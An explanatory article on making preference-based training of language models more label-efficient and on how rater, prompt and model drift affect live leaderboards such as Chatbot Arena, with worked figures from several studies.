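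In one of the team's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

### How many labels the method saved

Asghari and colleagues compared four methods.

| Method | Language model that writes the candidates | How the rule picks a pair |
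|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original, for every label | At random |
| Periodic | A new version every 25,600 labels | At random |
| Online | A new version every 64 labels | Two of sixteen at random |
| Information-directed | A new version every 64 labels | The pair with the most varied predictions |

The experiments measured each trained model's win rate against the original model on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000. The researchers say earlier work on active selection reported needing two to five times fewer labels, on a narrower range of prompts.

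The paper also claims a thousandfold saving, but this is an extrapolation. The team fitted each method's win rate with a curve of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants for that method. Extending the curves suggests that a million labels with the new method would match a billion offline. Since the experiment had 200,000 training prompts, this extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels tested.

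The projected saving depends heavily on b. It grows from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If b were only 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230 times. The tenfold saving has been measured, but confirming the thousandfold one would require a far larger experiment.

The offline and periodic methods train in much the same way, except that the periodic method uses fresher responses. The periodic method did much better, so fresh responses help even when the pairs are random. The online and information-directed methods differ mainly in how they choose pairs, and choosing them by uncertainty gave a further gain. The reward models in these two methods also differ slightly in design, but the team found that the new design alone did not improve the other methods.

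Compared with periodic training, the online method updates more often, trains the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its sixteen responses, and adds a small positive constant to every training signal. Without that constant, performance collapsed after a certain number of batches. Using smaller updates to delay the collapse or returning to an earlier version gave worse results. The tenfold saving comes from all these changes together, so it doesn't measure how much a developer would gain from better pairs alone.

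The simulator makes the test easier than real training. The same program supplied the labels and judged the final models, so a habit that the simulator rated highly but people disliked would have counted as an improvement. Its choices also followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with the same standard throughout, whereas human raters differ from one another. However, the simulator was a far larger model than the one being trained, and the team argues that its preferences are therefore complex enough for the results to have a fair chance of carrying over to people.

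The method needs fewer ratings because it uses more computation and makes training wait for raters. For every label, it generates 32 responses, of which 16 are candidates and 16 answer another prompt and are used to update the language model. Collecting 20,000 labels takes about 310 batches, and each batch can't begin until raters have finished the previous one. If each batch took them an hour, collection would take 13 days without a break.

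### Close pairs or clear gaps

Researchers disagree about which pairs of responses are most useful for training. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends near-ties, because their outcome is hardest to predict. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that pairs with a clear gap in quality made better training data. It tested selection rules from dueling-bandit theory, which are designed to keep showing good items. These rules often paired two strong responses, and the resulting data were worse for training than random pairs.

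Part of the disagreement comes from what a label has to teach. On a leaderboard, a vote between two models carries p(1 − p) units of information about the gap in their scores, so even contests are best. A reward model learns how much features of a response matter, such as accuracy or tone. One label then carries

$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

units of information about a feature's weight, where d is the difference between the two responses in that feature. Suppose that the weight is 1 and that the responses differ in nothing else. If d is 0.5, the better response wins 62% of the time and a label carries 0.06 units. If d is 2.4, it wins 92% of the time and a label carries 0.44 units, more than seven times as much. The outcome is easier to predict, but the responses differ enough to show what the feature is worth.

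Near-ties can be better still if the responses are very different. Suppose one response is 2.4 units more accurate, the other is 2.4 units better written, and both features have a weight of 1. The responses are tied, and a label gives 1.44 units of information about either weight if the other is known. Two almost identical responses are also a near-tie, but labeling them gives almost no information. A rule that looks only for small gaps in predicted quality may select either kind of pair. The variance rule of Asghari and colleagues usually avoids the second kind, because the networks' predictions are unlikely to differ much for nearly identical responses.

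Even a sensible selection rule may not help much. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The rule first selected for uncertainty and then filtered pairs by the predicted gap, but it gave little or no improvement over random selection on the same budget. The paper suggests this is partly because a well-trained language model already writes varied and relevant candidates, which leaves less for a selection rule to improve.

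### When optimistic exploration asks the wrong questions

Some online methods try new responses by using an optimistic reward model. Among the reward models that fit the labels well, they favour one that makes a high score look achievable, and they use it to train the language model. Comparisons show only differences between scores, so the methods measure scores relative to the average for a fixed mix of responses, called the calibration policy.

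Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that this can lead to useless comparisons. They start with VPO, a method that compares two responses from the current language model. Their example has only three possible responses. A is worth one point, and B and C are worth nothing. The calibration policy mostly produces A.

If the first comparison is between B and C, it doesn't show how either compares with A. Optimistic training then favours B and C, because both might be far better than A, and the language model almost stops writing A. The next comparison is therefore between B and C again, which can't show how good A is.

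The chance of escaping depends on r<sub>max</sub>, the largest score the reward model can give, and β, which sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the original language model. Li and Yan prove that, with at least 16% probability, the language model stays at least half a point below the best achievable result for up to ½e<sup>r<sub>max</sub>/β</sup> comparisons. If r<sub>max</sub> is 1 and β is 0.1, that is about 11,000 comparisons to choose between three responses.

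VPO does have a mathematical guarantee, set out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026). The bound on its total shortfall over T comparisons grows only as √T, but it also contains the factor e<sup>2r<sub>max</sub> + r<sub>max</sub>/β</sup>, which is about 160,000 with the same numbers. Even if the bound were just this factor times √T, it would guarantee an average shortfall below one point only after about 26 billion comparisons.

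Li and Yan show that comparing each new response with one from the original language model doesn't always fix this problem. Suppose the original model nearly always writes a terrible response, and two better responses differ by two points. Both win almost every comparison with the terrible one, so the labels don't show which of them is better.

Their own method compares a response from the current language model with one from the version just before it, and uses the current model as the reference point. The earlier version therefore improves along with the current one, and the comparisons help reduce the uncertainty that matters for the next update. The method's total shortfall grows at most as T<sup>(β+1)/(β+2)</sup>, without the exponential factor. For β = 0.1, halving the average shortfall takes about 4.3 times as many comparisons, compared with 4 times under a √T rule.

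These proofs concern a fixed list of responses to a single prompt. A language model can write far more responses than anyone could list, and it can apply what it learns from one prompt to another, which may help it avoid these failures. The examples prove that the older methods can fail badly, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

### Seeking unfamiliar comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base exploration on the comparisons collected so far. Their method, DEPO, describes each response by 512 numbers taken from the language model's internal activity. For two responses, it takes the difference between these descriptions, ψ, and calculates

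$$b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^{\top} V^{-1} \psi}$$

where γ sets the strength of the bonus. V starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix, and each past comparison adds its own ψψ<sup>⊤</sup>. If γ is 1, V starts at the identity and nobody has compared responses that differ in a given way, a difference of length one gets a bonus of 1. After 99 such comparisons, the bonus is 0.1. Adding it to the training objective is meant to keep the language model exploring where there are few comparisons.

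The team trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with DEPO, ordinary DPO and two earlier exploration methods, XPO and POPO. A reward model supplied the labels and also determined the win rates on two sets of prompts. AlpacaEval is a separate public benchmark.

| Method after three rounds | Win rate, familiar kinds of prompts | Win rate, general prompts | AlpacaEval score |
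|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5% | 91.2% | 36.1 |
| XPO | 72.9% | 91.6% | 38.2 |
| POPO | 73.2% | 92.4% | 40.1 |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 92.8% | 41.6 |

DEPO came first in each column, but its lead over POPO on general prompts was smaller than the reported uncertainty. On these measures, DEPO saved less than one round of labels compared with DPO, since its win rates after two rounds (68.9% and 89.5%) were both below DPO's after three. Doubling the weight of DEPO's bonus reduced its win rate on familiar kinds of prompts to 72.4%, no better than DPO's.

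The gains were larger on programming problems, where running the code decided which program was better. The model solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty problems after training with DEPO, compared with about 15% with the other three methods and 3.8% before training. Labels from running code cost little and have little noise, so this result is stronger evidence about exploration than about saving human ratings.

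Zhang and colleagues' results also support one of Li and Yan's warnings. They tested a variant of DEPO in which one response came from the previous round's model and the other from the original model. After three rounds, the variant's average reward on general prompts was −2.63, compared with 0.21 when both responses came from the current model. The team suggests that comparisons with the original model were too easy for the model to learn much from them.

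### Discounting labels when preferences change

If people's preferences change, training on old labels can make the language model write what raters no longer want. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that many training methods rely on preferences recorded at one time and treat them as permanent. An ordinary fit gives old and new labels equal weight, so it lags behind changes in preferences, just as a plain average does.

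Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to this problem by giving older labels less weight. At time T, a label from time t counts

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

times, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 13.5 time steps. This replaces the sharp cutoff of a window with a gradual one, and it involves the same compromise between noise and lag.

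The method requires knowing when raters gave each label, but not how their preferences changed. In Son and colleagues' theory, γ depends on the total amount of change, which organisers would have to guess. Their error bound shrinks as n<sup>−1/4</sup> with n labels, compared with n<sup>−1/2</sup> in standard results for fixed preferences. If the total change stays the same, halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as many labels instead of four.

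To test the method, the team trained a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters on 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps. One AI judge labelled the comparisons up to a certain point, and another labelled the rest. The researchers set the share of comparisons on which the judges disagreed, from 50% to 100%. They then measured how often the trained model favoured the second judge's preferred response.

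Suppose the switch comes at step 81 and the judges disagree on every comparison. Only 20% of the labels reflect current preferences, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. Discounting with γ at 0.95 gives that 20% about 65% of the total weight. Discounting raised accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points when the switch came late and the judges disagreed strongly, but it made little difference when they disagreed on no more than 70% of the comparisons.

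The team also simulated drift by gradually shifting from American answers in an opinion survey to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting gave an accuracy above 60%, compared with about 55% for methods that weighted all labels equally. Adding each label's date to the prompt hardly helped.

Discounting older labels worked as well as ordinary DPO when preferences didn't change, but this may not hold when labels are scarce. With γ at 0.95, 10,000 labels spread over 100 steps reduce noise only as much as about 3,900 equally weighted ones, so discounting labels that are still valid wastes paid ratings.

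The change in preferences was also unusually easy to correct for in these experiments. Real preferences seldom reverse suddenly on most comparisons. In a further test, which replaced a preference for helpfulness with one for safety, the team calculated γ from the date of the switch. An organisation collecting human ratings would have to infer that date from the ratings.

### Why training doesn't need a full ranking

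A leaderboard that reverses the order of two weak models has made a mistake, but a language model that rarely writes either of two bad responses loses almost nothing if training reverses their order. The usual training objective makes this precise. If r is a response's reward and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that the original model writes it, the ideal trained model writes it with a probability proportional to

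$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{\,r/\beta}$$

Suppose that β is 0.1 and the original model was equally likely to write any of the responses. A response one point worse than the best is then about 22,000 times less likely to appear than the best one. If another response is 1.2 points worse than the best, swapping these two lower responses in the ranking reduces the average reward by less than 0.00001 points. Confirming their order could take hundreds of ratings and would have no visible effect on the trained model.

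Near-ties among the top responses matter little, because choosing the wrong one lowers quality by at most the small gap between them. Training also doesn't require comparing responses to different prompts, because only score differences within a prompt affect the predicted choices and the ideal language model. So ratings only have to show which responses to a prompt are clearly better than the model's current ones.

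The resulting data are poorly suited to building a ranking, because few comparisons involve weak responses and most involve versions of the language model that no longer exist.

A correct order isn't always enough for training, either, because the size of the gaps between scores affects how fast the language model learns. In Asghari and colleagues' method, the training signal for a response is the reward model's predicted chance that it wins, minus one half, plus the small constant. Apart from that constant, two responses whose scores differ by 0.04 produce a signal of 0.01, while a difference of 1 produces 0.23. A reward model that ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score would therefore train the language model very slowly. For this reason, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) treats accuracy and the spread of scores as separate properties and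 tests reward models that differ in both.

Training can work with an incomplete ranking, but the developer still has to check that the new language model is better than the old one. This check needs fresh human comparisons rather than reward model scores, because training has pushed the responses towards the reward model's errors. The 730 decisive comparisons needed to detect a 56% win rate are less than 4% of a budget of 20,000.

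## What live rating platforms show about drift

On a live platform, the models, voters and prompts all change at once, so one change can hide another. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average model in Chatbot Arena's comparisons improved by 245 Elo points. A model from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against one from the start. Yet Chen and colleagues found that voters chose "both are bad" about as often at the end (20.6% of votes) as at the start (19.4%). Someone looking only at that share would have concluded that AI answers had barely improved.

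### Stricter voters

To isolate the voters' contribution to drift, Chen and colleagues kept only comparisons between fixed versions of two models. Some were dated versions that their developers described as unchanging. For others, the developers had published the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. The votes were blind, so a model's reputation couldn't affect them.

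The team gave each pair its own baseline and measured how verdicts on that pair changed over time. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. In 2024 alone, it rose by 1.91 points a month. The team also compared May to October 2023 with February to August 2024 directly, without a regression. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

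The extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, while the share of ties hardly changed. Voters who picked a winner still chose the stronger model about as often as before. Over 7.4 months in 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the total change.

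This is reassuring for leaderboards, which rank models by comparisons. But the figure pools all the pairs, so changes in opposite directions would cancel out. The test also left out pairs of models less than 20 Elo points apart. If the stronger model's share in a pair is 51%, a drop of 1.9 percentage points would reverse the ranking. The stronger model's share was also less steady in 2023, when it fell by up to 9.4 percentage points on a small set of early models with few votes.

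A ranking takes more votes when voters are stricter, even if its order doesn't change. Suppose a pair's share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%, about the drop that Chen and colleagues measured in 2024. Collecting 730 decisive votes then takes about 1,300 votes instead of 1,040.

Ties can make leads look smaller. Chen and colleagues' ratings count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. If the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes, a fall in the share of decisive votes from 70% to 56% would shrink its lead from 83 Elo points to 66, even if nobody changed their mind about which answers were better. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) publishes its scores with and without ties. In late 2026, leaving out ties removed about a quarter of the leading models' votes and widened the gap between first and fourth place from 19 points to 24.

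### Whether individual voters changed

The average verdict could become harsher because critical newcomers replaced early enthusiasts, so Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters whose recorded votes spanned at least a month. Within the same voter, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Among voters who judged the same pair more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30 points, although this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes. Newcomers' first votes also became 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" with each later month of arrival.

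Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge answers against the AI they are used to, and that newcomers in 2024 had already used better AI elsewhere. Seeing one strong model didn't make a voter's next verdict harsher, which is consistent with a standard that changes slowly. But the records don't include what other AI people had used. The average quality of the Arena's models also rose in almost a straight line, so any other influence that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. Voters may have demanded more, or they may have read more closely and noticed more flaws.

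A "voter" in these data is a network address, and people may share an address or use more than one. If a new person had been behind every returning address, the rise within addresses should have been close to the newcomers' 1.25 points, but it was 1.90. This suggests a real change within people, although returning voters differ from newcomers in other ways.

The records also lack the text of the prompts. Controlling for language, difficulty labels and conversation length lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points, and on easy English prompts it was 1.30. People may still have asked harder questions in ways the labels miss. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if unrecorded features biased the trend as strongly as the recorded ones, prompts would have to explain 23% of the variation in votes to account for the whole rise. The recorded features explain about 2%.

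These votes can't establish today's rate of rater drift. The data end in August 2024, and 92% of the votes come from that year. Pairs observed for at least six months showed a rise of 1.10 points a month, slower than the main estimate of 1.71. The main estimate also can't be a permanent pace, because the share would pass 100% within about four years.

### Removing a shared drift

Of the eighteen unchanged models with the most votes over at least four months, seventeen had a significantly rising share of "both are bad" votes, and the average trend was an increase of 1.40 percentage points a month. Anyone who tracked these models one at a time would have blamed the developers for the rise.

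For each model, Chen and colleagues used the other models as frozen references. They estimated each month's change from pairs that didn't include the model, then subtracted it from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Because a model's own votes played no part in its correction, this drop shows that all the models shared most of the drift.

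Three of the eighteen models still had a significant upward trend after the correction, and one had a downward trend. Correcting against a reference model removes only drift that affects both models equally. If voters came to dislike long answers, a model that writes long answers would lose more approval than a reference that writes short ones, and the correction would not remove that difference.

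### Models that change behind a name

Chen and colleagues excluded 23 of the Arena's 129 models because their names could refer to different versions over time, as ChatGPT's did between March and June 2023. Even a fixed version can behave differently if its operator changes its hidden instructions or its limit on answer length. Only eight of 40 supposedly fixed models passed the team's test for stable answer length. Llama-3-70b's answers grew by 5.9% a month, although its published weights can't have changed. A shift in the prompts could have contributed, so longer answers suggest item drift but don't prove it.

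Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that a model's name can stay the same while the version, the host or the votes behind its score change. In March 2026, Arena gave an older version of the image model grok-imagine-image a dated name and used the plain name for the latest version. In July, it recalculated claude-fable-5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast on or after July 1, without giving a reason in the log. In August, it replaced the scores of two versions of another image model, Cosmos3, because it had switched from an outside host to the models' native service.

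Setting old votes aside reduces precision. If only the last 1,000 of 3,000 votes count, the standard error rises by about 70%.

The tested version may also differ from the released one. Arena said the Llama 4 Maverick it had tested was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then added the public version to the leaderboard. Arena now requires developers who offer a model on its site before release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

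### Disputes over the mix

Singh and colleagues examined records of about two million comparisons and 243 models, mostly to learn which models Arena showed and which it withdrew. Most of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena published a reply disputing several of their figures.

Singh and colleagues found that models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for models from the Allen Institute for AI. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. Extra votes don't raise a model's score by themselves, but ten times as many votes cut its margin of error to about a third. They also give its developer more information about what voters ask and prefer.

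Arena and its critics disagree about the share of data that went to open models. Arena says its critics put the share at 8.8% and that the correct figure is 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' paper reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with published weights, or 38.6% together. So most of the apparent gap comes from what each side counts as open.

Singh and colleagues also report that the Arena had quietly withdrawn 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models named only 47. In its reply, the Arena didn't contest that count and promised to mark retired models clearly. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, such withdrawals changed the ranking when the prompts also shifted.

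Arena's reply didn't address the charge that prompts had changed. Suppose model X beats Y on 60% of English prompts but only 45% of others. In April 2023, when 23.9% of Arena prompts were not in English, X would have won 56.4% of comparisons. In January 2025, when 43.5% were not in English, it would have won 53.5%. Detecting X's lead would then have taken about 2,200 decisive votes instead of 640, even though neither model had changed.

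Rankings differ enough between languages for this to matter. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average when ranked within a family of related languages. One of them, Grok-4, came last of 52 models in the family that includes Arabic. Some of this movement is probably noise, since the analysis includes groups with as few as 50 votes.

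Singh and colleagues also criticize some developers for testing many private variants and publishing only the best result. Meta had 27 on the Arena in a single month. This practice can make a score fall after release without any drift, because the highest score is partly luck and tends to fall as new votes arrive. Arena puts the effect at about 11 Elo points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would be overrated by about 14 points on average with 3,000 decisive votes each, and by about 25 with 1,000 each.

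### How Arena samples and scores now

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, usually gives every public model the same chance of appearing, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and visitors' experience. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), named extra sampling of new or leading models as an example of such an adjustment. The current version drops the example but still permits the adjustment. At least one model in every comparison must be public, and at least 20% of comparisons must be between two public models. The rest may include an unreleased model that disappears after its test.

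Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes. At that count, the margins of error in Arena's tables are about 20 points either way. If some of the votes came from private testing, Arena labels the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Since July 2026, Arena has also published automatic scores, called AutoEval, for use while human votes accumulate.

Arena's score calculation reweights votes to correct for uneven sampling, but *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that it treats models as unchanging and weights old and new comparisons equally. When a model changes, Arena relies on people to notice and then rename it or set a cutoff date, as with claude-fable-5.

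Arena deliberately changed its mix of votes in May 2026. It began counting votes from the 10% of ordinary chat sessions that it had been turning into comparisons. Voters in these sessions favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects along with the scores and corrects for them. But the new votes also bring longer and harder prompts, with more coding, so scores can still move. Arena warned of small shifts as it added earlier votes from these sessions.

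### Ranks on the live leaderboard

A copy of Arena's mathematics leaderboard from autumn 2026 gives its top model a rank set of 1 to 40, wider than the 1 to 29 that Sargent and colleagues noted. The table compares that leaderboard with Arena's overall one.

| Leaderboard and place | Score | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1st | 1529 ± 34 | 273 | 1–40 |
| Mathematics, 3rd | 1526 ± 13 | 2,094 | 1–24 |
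| Mathematics, 7th | 1517 ± 10 | 4,248 | 1–30 |
| Overall, 1st | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Overall, 6th | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |

The overall ranges fit the rule that either of two models may rank higher if their uncertainty intervals overlap. The seventh mathematics model has almost the same number of votes as the overall leader and the same margin of error, but it has thirty possible ranks while the overall leader has three. This is because the mathematics model has far more rivals with scores close to its own, and many of their scores are uncertain too. The mathematics leader has the fewest votes of the three mathematics models in the table, which is a reason to suspect that luck helped it rank first.

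Even very large vote counts don't settle the order of models with close scores. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had 9.2 million votes on 427 models, and six points separated fifth place from tenth. Detecting a one-point gap between two models takes about 1.3 million decisive votes on that pair, by the formula for fixed quality. The published margins of error cover only sampling error, not any drift during the months when the votes came in.

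### How many votes survive in a small arena

A small study can lose half its votes before scoring begins. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a language model from the same starting point. Visitors at a conference and online then compared the models for four days. The agents received the votes on their own models, spent three more days training, and entered the new versions in a second round.

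| Votes in ordinary comparisons | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Cast | 1,685 | 1,444 |
| Accepted after checks | 1,291 | 1,319 |
| Used for the main ratings | 795 | 1,096 |

The team rejected votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers, and removed other votes it considered noisy. It then left out comparisons in which the models could search the web, because Arena ranks those separately. In the first round, 47% of the votes remained, and about 78% of those were decisive. At those rates, collecting 730 usable decisive votes on one pair of models would take about 2,000 votes, which is more than the whole first round collected for eleven models.

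The eleventh model, NVIDIA's own assistant built from the same starting point, was a frozen reference and the only model in both rounds. Voters often preferred longer answers, so Huang and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and formatting. After this adjustment, eight of the other ten models came closer to the reference in the second round, and the median gain was 28 Elo points.

Error in the reference's own score makes that gain less certain. If the reference received an average share of the votes, its score had a standard error of at least 29 points in the first round and 25 in the second. The change in its score therefore had a standard error of at least 38 points, and the same error affects all ten gains. If the reference scored too high by chance in the first round or too low in the second, every model would seem to improve. The largest gain, 172 points for the model that DeepSeek's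 agent trained, is harder to explain this way.

### Separating the three drifts

Rating several kinds of fixed reference in each period can separate the different sources of drift. One kind is a frozen model, but it still answers new prompts, so its results change when the prompts do. Chen and colleagues suggest saved prompts and answers as a stricter reference, because only the people judging them can change.

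| What people rate in both periods | What can change the result |
|---|---|
| Saved answers to old prompts | Raters |
| Unchanged models answering new prompts | Raters and prompts |
| The current product answering new prompts | Raters, prompts and the product |

Suppose that approval falls by 4 points for the saved answers, by 6 for the unchanged models and by 9 for the current product. Raters then account for 4 points, prompts for 2 and the product for the remaining 3. This subtraction assumes that the drifts are additive and affect each kind of material equally. The 4 points may also reflect both stricter standards and a change in who is rating. Separating the two requires following the same people over time, as Chen and colleagues tried to do.

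Organisers can correct for changes in the mix of prompts if they record the date of every vote, the exact version of each model, and the language and topic of the prompt. They can then give each type of prompt a fixed weight, so that the mix of languages and topics stays constant. Reweighting the Arena's January 2025 votes to match its April 2023 language mix would add noise, and about 16% more votes would be needed for the same precision.

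Models from different periods can be compared only if votes connect them. If raters compare January's models with February's, and February's with March's, the votes link January to March, but each link adds error. With an error of 10 Elo points per link, a chain of twelve monthly links has an error of about 35 points. If the same reference model is included every month, January's models and the following January's are each one link from it, and the error is about 14 points.

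### What the references cost

The number of ratings needed depends on how small a drift the organisers want to detect. At the rate Chen and colleagues measured, "both are bad" rises by 1.71 points a month. Detecting that change with the earlier standard of a 5% test and 90% power takes about 10,000 reference votes in each of the two months. Detecting a five-point change, or about three months' drift, takes about 1,200 votes in each period. A public website can collect that many, but at GDPval's $86 per grading they would cost about $100,000 per period. Having the same experts regrade the same saved answers would take fewer ratings, because differences between answers and between graders would largely cancel.

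Votes also need to come from several weeks. When Chen and colleagues allowed for events that affected everyone in a given week, their standard error rose from 0.07 to 0.18. More votes from the same week wouldn't have reduced the error from those events.

Detecting item drift through comparisons also takes many votes. If a product's win rate against a frozen model changes by six points from near one half, detecting the change takes about 1,460 decisive votes in each period. The total is four times the 730 votes needed to detect a 56% win rate once, because both measurements are noisy.

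Sharing one reference among more products reduces the extra ratings needed per product. Suppose people score k products separately and the organisers subtract the reference's score from each. The most efficient plan gives the reference √k times as many ratings as each product, and including the reference multiplies the total needed for a given precision by (1 + 1/√k)². With sixteen products, the reference gets 20% of the ratings and the total rises by 56%. With fifty products, the total rises by about 30%. If people instead compare each product directly with the reference, their votes also help to rank the product, so the increase can be smaller.

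A reference model becomes less useful as new models improve. If the average model is 490 Elo points stronger than the reference, twice Arena's gain over those fifteen months, it wins about 94% of the time, and a vote provides only a fifth as much information as one on an even pair. Organisers therefore need to add a newer reference and collect votes on both for a while before they withdraw the old one. Arena's policy lets it retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears, and requires developers to keep a listed model available for only 30 days. Models with published weights are safer references because organisers can keep running them themselves.
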